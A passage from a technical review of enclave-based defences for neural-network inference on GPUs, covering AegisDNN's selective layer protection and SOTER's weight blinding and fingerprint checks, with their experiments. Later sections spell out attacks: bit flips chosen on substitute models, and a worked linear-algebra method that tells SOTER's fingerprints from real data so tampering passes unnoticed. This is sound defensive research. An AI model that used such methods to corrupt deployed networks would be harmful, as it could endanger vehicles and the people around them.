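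A linear formula also suits random faults better than faults chosen by an attacker. Suppose an attacker can ruin a network completely through either of two layers that aren't neighbours. The true SDC probability stays at 1 until both layers are in the enclave, because the attacker can use whichever one is unprotected. The best linear fit to the four possible combinations of protected and unprotected layers predicts 0.75 with one layer protected and 0.25 with both, so it wrongly shows a benefit from protecting only one. This may partly explain why the largest error in the table is for ResNet-18, the only network that Xiang and colleagues profiled with a gradient-guided attack.

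### A network with four layers

For example, a network might have four layers that each take 1 ms on the GPU and 3, 20, 4 and 2 ms respectively in the enclave. Moving data in and out of the enclave adds 2 ms for each unbroken block of protected layers. With no protection, the SDC probability is 0.20. Protecting the weights of layers 1 to 4 lowers this by 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.05 respectively, and protecting layers 3 and 4 together lowers it by a further 0.02. The designer wants 90% dependability, meaning an SDC probability of at most 0.10.

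Layer 3 removes the most risk, but protecting it alone leaves 0.12, which is too high. Adding layer 4 gives

time = 1 + 1 + (4 + 2) + 2 = 10 ms

SDC = 0.20 − 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.05

Layers 1 and 3 also reach the target, but they are separate blocks and pay for the transfer twice:

time = 1 + 1 + (3 + 2) + (4 + 2) = 13 ms

SDC = 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.10

| Layers in the enclave | Time | SDC probability | Dependability |
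|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ms | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 9 ms | 0.12 | 88% |
| 3 and 4 | 10 ms | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 13 ms | 0.10 | 90% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 14 ms | 0.03 | 97% |
| 2 and 3 | 28 ms | 0.09 | 91% |
| All four | 31 ms | 0 | 100% |

Layers 3 and 4 are the best choice. Once layer 3 is in the enclave, adding layer 4 takes only 1 ms more and removes 0.07. Layer 2, like AlexNet's layer 17, is slow, and protecting it does little for dependability.

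### Choosing the layers and checking the deadlines

A designer can list all 16 arrangements of a four-layer network. For larger networks, AegisDNN uses dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of the network first and then uses the stored answers to solve longer ones.

When AegisDNN may protect only one block within a stretch of layers, it compares three options: protecting the whole stretch, leaving the first layer on the GPU and using the stored answer for the remaining layers, or leaving the last layer on the GPU and doing the same. It assigns an infinite running time to any arrangement whose predicted dependability is too low, so it never picks one. In the four-layer network, the best option for layers 3 and 4 is to protect both, which takes 8 ms. Running layer 2 on the GPU brings the total to 9 ms, and running layer 1 there brings it to 10 ms.

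To allow several blocks, AegisDNN tries each possible point for splitting the stretch of layers in two, divides the permitted blocks between the two parts and adds up their times. One part may fall short of the dependability target as long as the two together meet it. The experiments allowed up to five blocks.

AegisDNN next checks whether the computer can run all its networks on time. It divides each network's execution time by the interval between its inputs and adds up the results. If the total exceeds 100%, the computer can't keep up. Three copies of the four-layer network, each receiving a frame every 50 ms, would use 3 × 10/50 = 60% with layers 3 and 4 protected, but 186% with all layers protected. When time is left over, AegisDNN tries to increase dependability. Here it could also protect layer 1 in all three copies, which would raise dependability to 97% and the total to 84%.

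A total below 100% doesn't guarantee every deadline, since a frame can arrive while another network holds the lock. This is acceptable in a soft real-time system, which tolerates an occasional late result. For hard real-time systems, which don't, Xiang and colleagues also give a way to calculate the longest possible response:

longest response = own computation + waiting for locks + work by higher-priority tasks + lower-priority tasks already holding a device

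More higher-priority work can arrive during a longer response time, so the calculation must be repeated until the result stops growing. If the final result exceeds the deadline, AegisDNN rejects the arrangement.

AegisDNN's search took 243 milliseconds for seven networks, where trying every combination would have taken an estimated 2.3 trillion years. With two networks, AegisDNN took 80 milliseconds and trying every combination took 508 seconds. The solutions from both methods gave a correct answer on time in 97% of cases.

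### The experiments

The test computer had an Intel 7700K processor, 16 GB of memory, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Super graphics card and the full 128 MB of enclave memory. This is desktop hardware, and Xiang and colleagues didn't test a vehicle's computer. They ran two sets of networks for ten minutes at a time:

| | Networks and deadlines | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| Task set 1, a car with several cameras | LeNet (30 and 50 ms), PilotNet (50 and 80 ms), AlexNet (200, 250 and 300 ms) | Floating point |
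| Task set 2, an image classification server | ResNet-18 (100, 200, 200 and 400 ms), AlexNet (500 and 500 ms) | 8-bit integers |

Task set 1 was tested against random bit flips and, separately, against targeted flips of critical bits found with BinFI. Task set 2 was tested against bit flips chosen by the gradient-guided search of Rakin and colleagues. The required dependability was 90% at a bit error rate of one in a million and 98% at one in ten million.

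Xiang and colleagues compared AegisDNN with running everything on the GPU and running everything in the enclave. They also tried a simpler version of AegisDNN that protects the layers with the highest individual SDC probabilities, without considering time or combinations of layers. The first table gives dependability, the share of outputs that match the fault-free ones, whether or not they arrive on time.

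| Task set, BER and attack | AegisDNN | Simple version | All in enclave | All on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one in a million, random | 98% | 89% | 100% | 82% |
| 1, one in a million, targeted | 93.1% | 73.9% | 100% | 57.9% |
| 1, one in ten million, random | 98% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| 1, one in ten million, targeted | 98.3% | 82.9% | 100% | 76.5% |
| 2, one in a million, gradient-guided | 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

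The second gives the share of missed deadlines.

| Task set and BER | AegisDNN | Simple version | All in enclave | All on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one in a million | 1.5% | 96.9% | 97.15% | 0% |
| 1, one in ten million | 0.1% | 0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| 2, one in a million | 1.7% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 0% |

AegisDNN was the only system to meet both requirements. Running everything in the enclave gave perfect answers, but they nearly always came too late. Protecting only the few most vulnerable layers can also fail. The simple version scored 0% on task set 2 because the attacker could still break every output through the layers left on the GPU.

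Xiang and colleagues relaxed some deadlines for a hard real-time test because task set 1, with its original deadlines, failed AegisDNN's analysis at any dependability of 80% or more. With the longer deadlines, AegisDNN missed none in ten minutes, and its dependability was 94.1% under targeted faults and 97% under random faults.

### What the 88.8% means

The paper's introduction puts AegisDNN's misclassification rate as much as 88.8% below that of unprotected GPU execution. This is a relative reduction. It matches the result for random faults at the higher error rate, where wrong outputs fell from 18% to 2%:

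(18 − 2) ÷ 18 = 88.9%

The absolute improvement is 16 percentage points. The results also include reductions larger than 88.8%. Wrong outputs fell by 93%, from 23.5% to 1.7%, under targeted faults at the lower error rate, and by 99.5% on task set 2.

Another headline figure, a response time 99.9% shorter than with everything in the enclave, means less than it seems to because the all-enclave system was so overloaded that its average response took over a thousand times the deadline. The queue in an overloaded system keeps growing, so a longer test would have made the reduction look even larger.

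For task set 2, the share of outputs that were both correct and on time is 98.3% in the AegisDNN paper's text but 98.8% in its chart. If 1.7% of deadlines were missed, the share can't exceed 98.3%, so the chart must be wrong. The text also reports success at both error rates for both task sets, but the charts cover task set 2 only at the higher rate. In the hard real-time test, the first LeNet task has a deadline of 40 ms in the paper but 100 ms in the conference slides by Xiang and colleagues, and the longer deadline would be much easier to meet.

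A more serious puzzle is how some AlexNet tasks could reach 90% dependability and still meet their deadlines. Faults in layer 19's weights alone changed 39% of AlexNet's answers, so it is hard to see how a task could reach 90% with that layer on the GPU. But moving the layer into the enclave adds 262 ms, which is longer than the deadlines of two of the three AlexNet tasks in task set 1. In the comparison with exhaustive search, AlexNet had only 100 ms.

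Xiang and colleagues don't list the layers AegisDNN chose or the dependability of each network, so we can't settle this from the published results. Their dependability figures combine all the networks, and AlexNet produces only about one output in eight if each task runs once per deadline. If 39% of AlexNet's outputs were wrong and every other network made no errors, the combined figure would still be 95%. That would pass the 90% threshold but wouldn't explain the 98% measured under random faults. Anyone who reproduces the design should report each network's dependability separately.

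It is also unclear what counts as an error for PilotNet, because it outputs a steering angle rather than a label. Xiang and colleagues don't say how far the angle had to move before they counted it as wrong, and the choice of threshold made a large difference in the BinFI tests.

### What stays exposed

AegisDNN lowers the chance that a fault changes the output, but it doesn't detect faults. A car using it would need a separate check, such as keyed checksums over the weights exposed on the GPU, to detect bit flips so that it can repair the network or slow down.

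A dependability of 90% is also a low standard for a vehicle. At 20 frames a second, it allows two wrong outputs every second on average. The errors may not be spread evenly, because a flipped weight stays in memory. A car might cope with one wrong frame in ten, but the same average could also mean that one attack in ten makes every frame wrong while the other nine have no effect, and a car probably could not cope with that.

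The percentages hold only for the error rates tested. ResNet-18 has about 93 million bits of weights, so a BER of one in a million means 93 flips, seven times the 13 that Rakin and colleagues needed to ruin it. That is a severe test for ResNet-18, but passing a test at the same rate is little evidence that a larger network would withstand a careful attacker. STAFI crashed a simulated car with two flips. In the 6.1 billion bits of the openpilot example, two flips are a BER of about one in three billion, some 300 times lower than the lowest rate in the AegisDNN tests. A defender who protected only enough layers to make random faults at one in ten million harmless could still be vulnerable to those two flips.

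The threat model has a similar gap. Xiang and colleagues treat the operating system as untrusted, but they argue that even a compromised one can't easily change another program's memory, and they measure every attack as a number of flipped bits. An attacker who gains root, as in GPUBreach, can change whatever enters or leaves the enclave, and a bit error rate can't describe that. AegisDNN's percentages therefore apply only while the attacker's program lacks root. Xiang and colleagues also exclude attacks that delay or stop the computation, arguing that people would notice the missing output and a human driver could take over, but a driverless robot has no driver to do that.

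Size is the other obstacle for the openpilot-like network, because the enclave would hold only about a sixth of its weights. At the median speed, the GPU leaves 8 of every 50 milliseconds for the extra time the enclave needs, including all copying. AegisDNN also assumes a feed-forward network that processes each input independently, so it would need to be extended for a driving network that carries features from one frame to the next.

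### Did the attacker get to adapt?

A fair test of selective protection lets the attacker search again after the defender has chosen which layers to protect, because a real attacker would look for the best bits to flip in the remaining layers. If the attacker can use only the best bits from an earlier search of the whole network, and the defender then protects the layers containing them, the attack is bound to fail.

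Xiang and colleagues write that the attacker flips the critical bits found by each tool, but they don't say whether they ran the search again on the exposed layers. They can't have repeated it for each AlexNet arrangement, because they estimate that finding AlexNet's critical bits takes 150 hours for a single input image, and profiling all 1,024 arrangements took only 72 hours. They profiled AlexNet with random faults. Profiling ResNet-18's 512 arrangements took 28 hours, or a little over three minutes each, which might be enough for a new gradient search on each one. The 99.5% on task set 2 would be strong evidence only if they ran those new searches.

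An attacker shut out of some layers might find useful bits in others by running a new search, since Rakin and colleagues found that in ResNets their search spread its flips fairly evenly across layers. By contrast, *Aegis* (2023), an unrelated defence with a similar name, includes tests against adaptive versions of several attacks. It lets each input leave the network early at a randomly chosen exit, so the attacker doesn't know which layers will produce the answer.

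### Do hidden weights stop a targeted attack?

Xiang and colleagues answer that no real attacker could run such a search. BinFI and the gradient-guided search both need all of the network's weights, and AegisDNN keeps some of them encrypted. On this view, the targeted tests were harsher than any attack the system would face in use.

The argument fails for openpilot because anyone can download its weights. It was somewhat convincing for private networks in 2021, but later work has weakened it.

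The attacker can leave the hidden layers unchanged and only needs to estimate how they respond to changes elsewhere. An approximate copy may be enough for that. *DeepHammer* had already proposed in 2020 training a substitute network on the victim's answers, finding the damaging bits in the substitute and flipping the same bits in the victim.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate such a copy can be. Their attacker takes a public network with the same architecture, replaces its layers with the victim's exposed ones where possible, and trains the result on the victim's answers to a small number of queries. They grouped AegisDNN with SOTER, which also shields layers in the middle of a network, and tested SOTER as the representative. With 20% of the layers shielded, the copies were on average 3.76 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded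 network, compared with 4.28 times with no shielding. In one test with ten image categories, the copy was 92.6% accurate with partial shielding, 95.9% with none and 19.9% with full shielding.

SOTER also disguises the weights it sends to the GPU, while AegisDNN leaves them readable, so AegisDNN would probably do no better with the same share of layers shielded. But Zhang and colleagues studied stealing networks and didn't test whether flipping bits chosen on a copy also damages the original. Their method also works best when the target network was trained from a public one, as many are.

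Other attacks start with less knowledge of the network. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, ranked weights by magnitude and used statistical reconstruction to find vulnerable bits. Flipping 20 bits cut the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a classifier for small devices, from 69.84% to 9%. CoarseHammer, which needs no knowledge of the weights, could hit the high-precision parameters of the layers that remain on the GPU. The networks it ruined include ResNet-18, which was also used to test AegisDNN.

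Nobody seems to have tried these attacks on AegisDNN. It may resist some of them, particularly if its profile leads it to protect the layers whose high-precision parameters matter most. Hiding weights probably still makes it harder for an attacker to cause a specific wrong answer. But a designer shouldn't rely on secrecy to stop someone who only wants the network to fail, and should choose which layers to protect by testing attacks on whatever remains exposed.

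### Later work

Xiang's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Predictable and Dependable Real-Time DNN Inference*, extends the design to AegisDNN++. It combines the method for choosing which layers to protect with DART, an earlier scheduler that spreads a network's work across several processors in a pipeline. This should make better use of the GPU and CPU, but it still leaves some layers unprotected.

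Babar and Hasan (2022), in *Real-Time Scheduling of TrustZone-enabled DNN Workloads*, went back to putting every layer in the enclave and tried to make that faster. They argue that protecting a few layers doesn't suit applications that need all of them protected. They used TrustZone, the equivalent of an enclave on Arm processors, which are more common in embedded devices. Their TrustZone software gave a program only 8 MB of protected memory, so a network has to be run in pieces, and each switch into and out of the protected area takes time. Their method runs layers from several networks each time it enters the protected area. In simulations with a busy processor, it found workable schedules for 21% more task sets than a standard scheduler.

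Babar and Hasan (2024), in *DeepTrustRT*, developed this for hard real-time systems and tested it on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. They compressed the networks until each layer fitted, then combined layers as before, which cut the number of switches by up to a factor of 11. In a test with drone autopilot software, sending one layer at a time made two tasks miss their deadlines, while combining layers let every task finish on time. They criticise AegisDNN for allowing missed deadlines, which is fair for its main design but overlooks its hard real-time test. Their own system is far too slow for driving, as protection added between 1.3 and 7 seconds to the response times of three small networks.

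Chip designers are trying to protect the accelerator's own memory so that developers don't have to choose between a safe CPU and a fast GPU. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes designs that encrypt the data and attach a code that reveals any change, so the accelerator can detect tampering in every layer. The overhead is still substantial, especially for networks limited mainly by memory speed, because the accelerator also has to fetch and check the codes. This approach also needs new hardware.

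For a device with an ordinary GPU, the remaining option is to run the computation on the GPU and check the results. In *Soter*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) list the lack of any integrity check on the GPU's layers among AegisDNN's shortcomings, and they designed SOTER to provide such a check.

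## Checking work sent to an untrusted GPU with hidden test inputs: SOTER

SOTER runs most of a network on the GPU, lets the enclave quickly detect wrong results, and tries to hide the weights it sends out. Shen and colleagues, who presented it in July 2022, assume that the attacker can read and change everything outside the enclave, including GPU memory and the data passing between the enclave and the GPU. In one of their examples, an intruder in a self-driving system alters the weights of an obstacle detector so that the car gets wrong navigation instructions.

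SOTER divides a network into operators, which are single steps such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. Other common operators are convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, and pooling, which replaces each small group of values with its average (mean-pooling) or largest value (max-pooling).

### Multiplying the weights by a secret number

An operator F may go to the GPU if it satisfies this equation for an input X and a number μ:

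(μ⁻¹ × μ) · F(X) = μ⁻¹ · F(μX)

Multiplying F's input by μ also multiplies its output by μ, so dividing the output by μ gives the original output. If F multiplies its input by weights, scaling the weights has the same effect as scaling the input. By default, SOTER gives each eligible operator an 80% chance of going to the GPU. For each operator sent there, the enclave picks a secret random μ, which Shen and colleagues call a blinding coin, and sends the GPU only the scaled weights.

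Suppose an operator has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4. The correct output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. With a coin of 5, the GPU receives the weights 10 and −5 and computes 30 − 20 = 10. The enclave divides by 5 and gets 2.

The data doesn't have to return to the enclave after every operator. Suppose the GPU next runs a ReLU and then a second operator with a weight of 3 and a coin of 0.5. The ReLU leaves the 10 unchanged, and the second operator multiplies it by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to give 15. The enclave divides by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and gets 6, the same as with the original weights.

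Operators that stay in the enclave could reveal the coins. If the enclave receives the 10, recovers the 2, applies ReLU and sends 2 back to the GPU, the attacker sees both numbers. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the attacker can divide 10 by 2 to get the coin, 5. SOTER prevents this by multiplying the outgoing value by another coin. It also replaces an operator's coin after n² inferences, where n is the size of the weight matrix. With n = 1,000 and 20 frames a second, that is about every 14 hours.

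### How much the disguise hides

Shen and colleagues claim semantic security, which means that an attacker can learn nothing significant about the weights from their disguised form. Multiplying a whole matrix by one number, the coin, can't achieve that because the ratios between weights stay the same. Multiplying by 5 turns the weights 2 and −1 into 10 and −5, and the first is still −2 times the second. The attacker can also see which weights are zero and which are largest, and anyone with two candidate networks can tell which one the device is running. Openpilot's weights are public, so dividing one disguised weight by its original reveals the coin.

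In the SOTER paper's test, an attacker trained a copy of the network from random starting weights, using synthetic data a tenth the size of the training set. SOTER resisted this about as well as eNNclave, a system that replaces the exposed weights with public ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who started from a public network. In another of their tests with ten image categories, the copy of a SOTER-protected network was 76.9% accurate, compared with 83.7% with no protection and 24.4% when the attacker saw only the network's answers.

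SOTER was better at hiding which images a network was trained on. *TEESlice* (2024) ranks it first among five defences in 13 of 20 such tests, but reports that SOTER has much higher latency because it keeps more layers in the enclave than the others. A defender against fault injection should judge SOTER by its integrity check and treat its disguise as a minor obstacle to attackers.

### Building fresh test inputs from ten stored ones

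A device can check an untrusted processor by giving it an input whose correct output is already known. *VerIDeep* (2018) did this for networks running in the cloud. The customer prepares natural-looking inputs whose outputs change noticeably if anyone alters the weights, then compares the cloud's outputs with the correct ones.

SOTER checks individual operators rather than whole networks during every inference. An attacker watching the traffic would soon recognize a fixed set of test inputs by their repetition and answer only those correctly. Computing the correct output for a new test input in the enclave would be slow, because the CPU takes up to 30 times as long as the GPU to run such an operator.

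SOTER's solution is to compute ten input-output pairs for each GPU operator before the network starts, using random inputs, and then combine them. If the stored inputs are X₁ to Xₙ and their outputs are y₁ to yₙ, then for any numbers a₁ to aₙ

F(a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ) = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

The enclave picks some of the stored input-output pairs, draws a random coefficient a for each, and adds up the inputs weighted by these coefficients to make a new fingerprint. The same weighted sum of the outputs gives the correct answer without running the operator.

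The GPU operator from the earlier example has scaled weights of 10 and −5. The enclave might have stored these two pairs:

| Stored input | Stored output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| (2, −1) | 20 + 5 = 25 |

With the random numbers 3 and −2, the fingerprint is 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (2, −1) = (−1, 5), and the expected answer is 3 × 5 − 2 × 25 = −35. An honest GPU computes 10 × (−1) − 5 × 5 = −35 and passes. If a bit flip changes the weight 10 to −10, the GPU returns 10 − 25 = −15, and the enclave raises an alarm.

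Combining stored pairs takes far less computation than running a large operator. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications, whereas combining ten stored pairs takes about 82,000.

Whenever the enclave sends data to the GPU, it also sends a fingerprint, and the attacker shouldn't be able to tell the two apart. SOTER therefore always keeps the network's first two operators in the enclave. Otherwise, an attacker who knew the camera image would recognise it on its way to the GPU.

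That precaution fails when the weights are public. An attacker who controls openpilot's computer can run the first two operators on the camera frame, using a separate copy of the network, and work out what the real data should be, up to the secret scaling. Any input that doesn't match is a fingerprint. To prevent this, the enclave would have to disguise the real data too, for example by adding random noise that it can later remove.

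### Where the equations fail

The first equation requires only that an operator scales. The second also requires it to be additive, meaning that the output for a sum of two inputs equals the sum of their separate outputs. Matrix multiplication, convolution and mean-pooling have both properties when they have no bias. Shen and colleagues state that every operator satisfying the first equation also satisfies the second, and they count ReLU and max-pooling among them. This is wrong, as a single ReLU shows:

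ReLU(1 + (−1)) = ReLU(0) = 0

ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 + 0 = 1

Max-pooling fails in the same way. The groups (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have a largest value of 3, so the two results add up to 6. But the sum of the groups is (3, 3), whose largest value is 3.

If the enclave applied the combination rule to ReLU or max-pooling, a GPU that computed everything correctly would keep failing the check. Shen and colleagues report no false alarms, so their software probably doesn't apply the rule as the paper describes it. It may send fingerprints only to linear operators, in which case an attacker could do every multiplication correctly and tamper with the ReLU results. In VGG19, only 18 of the 41 operators eligible for the GPU are linear. In a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, 311 of 360 operators are linear.

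The paper also doesn't explain how the enclave checks later operators when several run on the GPU in a row. It describes the check only for the operator that receives data from the enclave. If each eligible operator has an 80% chance of going to the GPU, an unbroken run contains about five of them on average in a long network. Sending one fingerprint through the whole run would not work if the run contains a ReLU, because the run as a whole is then not additive.

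The safest fix is to run ReLU and max-pooling in the enclave, since they need little arithmetic, and to check each linear operator separately. Data then has to move between the enclave and the GPU much more often, which takes time.

The scaling rule works for ReLU only if the coin is positive, as Shen and colleagues state. For example, a coin of −2 turns an intermediate result of −3 into 6, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Dividing by −2 then gives −3, but the correct answer is 0.

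SOTER doesn't discuss biases, which can break both equations. In the earlier example with coins of 5 and 0.5, suppose the second operator also adds a bias of 1, so the correct answer is 7. If the enclave scales the bias only by that operator's coin, 0.5, the GPU returns 15 + 0.5 = 15.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 6.2. The enclave has to scale the bias by the product of all the coins so far, 2.5. The GPU then returns 15 + 2.5 = 17.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 7.

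Biases also make fingerprints incorrect. An operator that computes 2x + 1 turns 1 into 3 and 2 into 5. Adding these pairs gives an expected output of 8 for an input of 3, but the correct output is 7, because the sum includes the bias twice. The enclave can subtract the extra bias, or keep biases off the GPU and add them itself.

Shen and colleagues have released their code, and ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists its last update as October 2023. Anyone planning to reuse it should first check which operators receive fingerprints and how the code scales biases. A simple test is to run it with an honest GPU and fingerprints containing both positive and negative numbers. If the code checks ReLU with the combination rule, false alarms will appear almost at once.

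### Speed compared with AegisDNN and a full enclave

Shen and colleagues ran six networks on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They compared SOTER with AegisDNN and with MLCapsule, which runs the whole network in the enclave. AegisDNN's code is not public, so they wrote their own version. Each figure is an average over 10,000 inputs, in milliseconds.

| Network | Enclave | GPU | Transfers | Integrity check | SOTER total | AegisDNN total |
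|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| AlexNet | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 | 2.33 |
| VGG19 | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 | 43.70 |
| ResNet152 | 92.18 | 33.97 | 25.98 | 14.75 | 153.88 | 146.56 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.65 | 13.71 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 62.97 | 58.63 |
| Transformer | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 | 633.12 |

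The totals are taken from the paper, and some don't equal the sum of their parts. SOTER's parts add up to 166.88 ms for ResNet152 and 66.98 ms for DenseNet121, and AegisDNN's parts for ResNet152 add up to 1 ms more than the total given.

The check takes roughly a tenth of SOTER's time. Most of the rest is spent in the enclave, which is slow even when it runs only a fifth of the eligible operators. SOTER also moves data between the enclave and the GPU more often than AegisDNN does, because it chooses operators at random instead of in blocks. For ResNet152, transfers took 26 ms with SOTER and 7 ms with AegisDNN.

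Shen and colleagues report that SOTER's latency was 1.03 to 1.27 times AegisDNN's, although the largest ratio in their tables is 1.24. Running everything in the enclave took 1.21 to 4.29 times as long as SOTER. SOTER's outputs were as accurate as those of the unprotected networks, as expected when the scaling cancels out.

These times are hard to reconcile with those in the AegisDNN paper. On these figures, AlexNet would take at most 2.88 × 4.29 = 12.4 ms in a full enclave. AegisDNN reports that moving just two of AlexNet's layers into an enclave added more than 1.4 seconds. Both teams used Intel SGX, and neither paper explains a difference of that size. A designer can't use either set of timings to predict those on another device.

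For VGG19, sending 20% of the eligible operators to the GPU was sometimes slower than sending 10%, because data transfers take up much of the time saved by running an isolated operator there. Latency then fell as the share rose. It also varied from run to run, depending on whether the random choice put computationally heavy operators on the GPU or in the enclave. A vehicle should use one fixed arrangement whose worst-case time has been measured.

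The fingerprints may also need too much memory. VGG19's second convolution has about 3.2 million input numbers and as many output numbers, so one stored input-output pair takes 26 MB at 32 bits per number. Ten pairs for this single operator take 257 MB, twice the 128 MB of protected memory on older SGX processors. Shen and colleagues don't explain how such pairs fit, or how the checks for the whole of VGG19 can take only 4.56 ms. Smaller test images would solve both problems, since a convolution accepts images of any size, but an attacker could then identify the fingerprints by their size.

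On this evidence, SOTER would be too slow for the openpilot-like network. In all six networks, the enclave, transfers and checks together took more than twice as long as the GPU, and that overhead would far exceed the 8 ms left in each frame.

### A test against random tampering

To test the integrity check, Shen and colleagues randomly changed the weights of GPU operators 10,000 times. SOTER detected every change, 99.9% of them with fewer than ten fingerprints. They don't specify how large the changes were. Size matters because a CPU and a GPU round their sums slightly differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small differences, and tampering within that tolerance will pass.

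The paper also mentions a theoretical analysis behind the 99.9% but doesn't give the calculation. The number fits an attacker who tampers with either the real data or the fingerprint and has to guess which is which. Each guess then has an even chance of hitting the fingerprint, so the chance of detection within ten attempts is

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 99.9%

On that reading, up to ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames a second, could pass before an alarm. That is more than a third of the average time STAFI's steer-right fault took to push a simulated car out of its lane. SOTER should usually detect a changed weight sooner, because the change affects every fingerprint that passes through the operator.

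A random change is also the easiest kind of tampering to catch because it affects the real data and the fingerprints alike, as an accidental fault or a blind bit flip in a weight would. An adaptive attacker, who knows how SOTER works, would try to identify the fingerprints and then answer them correctly. The experiment didn't include such an attacker.

Shen and colleagues tested whether fingerprints stand out from ordinary inputs by measuring the distances between them. Randomly chosen fingerprints had a bell-shaped distribution of distances, like ordinary inputs, whereas a fixed set of fingerprints gave a clearly different pattern. But this test can miss the fact that SOTER's fingerprints all lie on a flat surface, because vectors on such a surface can have the same distribution of distances as vectors that aren't.

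### All the fingerprints lie in a small space

In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* how to defeat SOTER's integrity check completely. Their attack works even if the enclave functions perfectly and leaks nothing. The weakness is in the design, so fixing software bugs would not remove it.

An example with three dimensions shows the problem. Suppose each input consists of three numbers, and the enclave has stored the two inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every fingerprint is then

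a × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b)

The third number is always the sum of the first two, whatever random values the enclave picks for a and b, so all the fingerprints lie on one plane through the origin. Real data can lie anywhere in the space and will almost never fall exactly on that plane.

| Input sent to the GPU | First + second | Third | Attacker's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 1) | 1 | 1 | Fingerprint, so compute it correctly |
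| (2, 1, 5) | 3 | 5 | Real data, so change the result |
| (−4, 7, 3) | 3 | 3 | Fingerprint, so compute it correctly |

SOTER has ten stored inputs per operator, so its fingerprints lie in a space of at most ten dimensions. The inputs to a layer of a large network often contain thousands of numbers. An attacker who knows that space can use simple linear algebra to tell, almost certainly, whether each incoming input is a fingerprint or a real input.

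### Learning the space from the traffic

The attacker doesn't know the stored inputs and sees the fingerprints only when they are mixed with real data. Saini and colleagues solve this by comparing two batches of traffic, since the fingerprints in both come from the same small space while the real data has nothing systematic in common.

The simplest case has one stored input, (1, 1, 2), in three dimensions, so every fingerprint is a multiple of it. The attacker records two inferences, each with one fingerprint and one piece of real data in an unknown order:

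- The first contains (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 0). Every combination of these two has a third number equal to twice the second.
- The second contains (3, 3, 6) and (0, 1, 0). Every combination of these two has a third number equal to twice the first.

Each pair defines a plane, and the two planes cross in a line. Both rules hold on that line, so the second number equals the first and the third is twice the first, which gives the multiples of (1, 1, 2). The attacker has found the direction of the secret stored input without knowing which vector in either inference was the fingerprint.

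For SOTER, the attacker needs at least ten inferences in each batch, plus one or two extra in case some random combinations duplicate others. The attacker then solves a system of linear equations to find the space that the two batches share. If each inference carries one fingerprint and one real input for the operator, the method needs a little over 30 dimensions to separate them, far fewer than most layers have.

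At 20 frames a second, 24 inferences take 1.2 seconds. But successive frames from a moving car look alike, so the real data in the two batches could also match, not just the fingerprints. An attacker who controls the computer can avoid this by choosing frames from different parts of a drive or by feeding the network unrelated images while the car is parked.

The attacker doesn't need to know in advance how many inputs the enclave has stored. At first, each inference adds two independent directions to the recorded data, one from the real data and one from the fingerprint. If the enclave has stored ten inputs, the fingerprints add no new directions after ten inferences, so each inference adds only one, from the real data. The attacker can therefore find the number of stored inputs by counting the inferences before the growth slows.

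Saini and colleagues tested this attack on a simulation of SOTER's protocol, not on the released software or a real driving network. They drew the real data from a normal distribution and did the calculations with whole numbers that wrap around at the prime 2³¹ − 1, which avoids rounding errors. The attack succeeded every time when each batch had at least ten observations, and never when it had fewer.

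Success rates in a real network could differ at first. Real activations often have patterns, such as channels that are nearly always zero, and floating-point rounding puts a fingerprint very close to the small space rather than exactly in it. An attacker would have to tolerate small deviations and perhaps collect more traffic. But the patterns can also help the attacker. If the real data has just passed through a ReLU in the enclave, it contains no negative numbers after scaling by a positive coin, so a random fingerprint with negative numbers would stand out.

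The paper's abstract mentions recovering one layer's secrets in about six minutes, but that figure is for a separate attack on TransLinkGuard, a system that hides a language model's weights. The time to attack SOTER grew predictably with the size of the input and the number of stored vectors.

### Why more randomness from the same vectors doesn't help

SOTER already lets the enclave build each fingerprint from a random selection of stored inputs. Saini and colleagues tested selections of different sizes and found that smaller ones only delay the attack. Any combination of three or four of the ten vectors is still inside the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker needs more inferences to see all of it, but the success rate still reaches 100%.

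Storing more vectors has the same weakness. The attacker has to collect more traffic and solve a larger system of equations, but in the tests the attack still succeeded every time. In principle, the enclave could store enough vectors for the fingerprints to fill the whole space, leaving the attacker unable to distinguish them from real inputs, but that would defeat the purpose of storing them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, combining 2,048 stored pairs already takes as many multiplications as running the layer, and the pairs take up as much memory as its weights.

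Replacing the stored vectors with fresh random ones for every check would close this gap, but the enclave would have to compute each correct answer from scratch. Saini and colleagues timed both methods on one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B while studying TransLinkGuard. Combining ten stored vectors took 0.23 ms of CPU time in the enclave, whereas a fresh vector took more than 70 ms, so a single check would miss the deadline for a camera frame.

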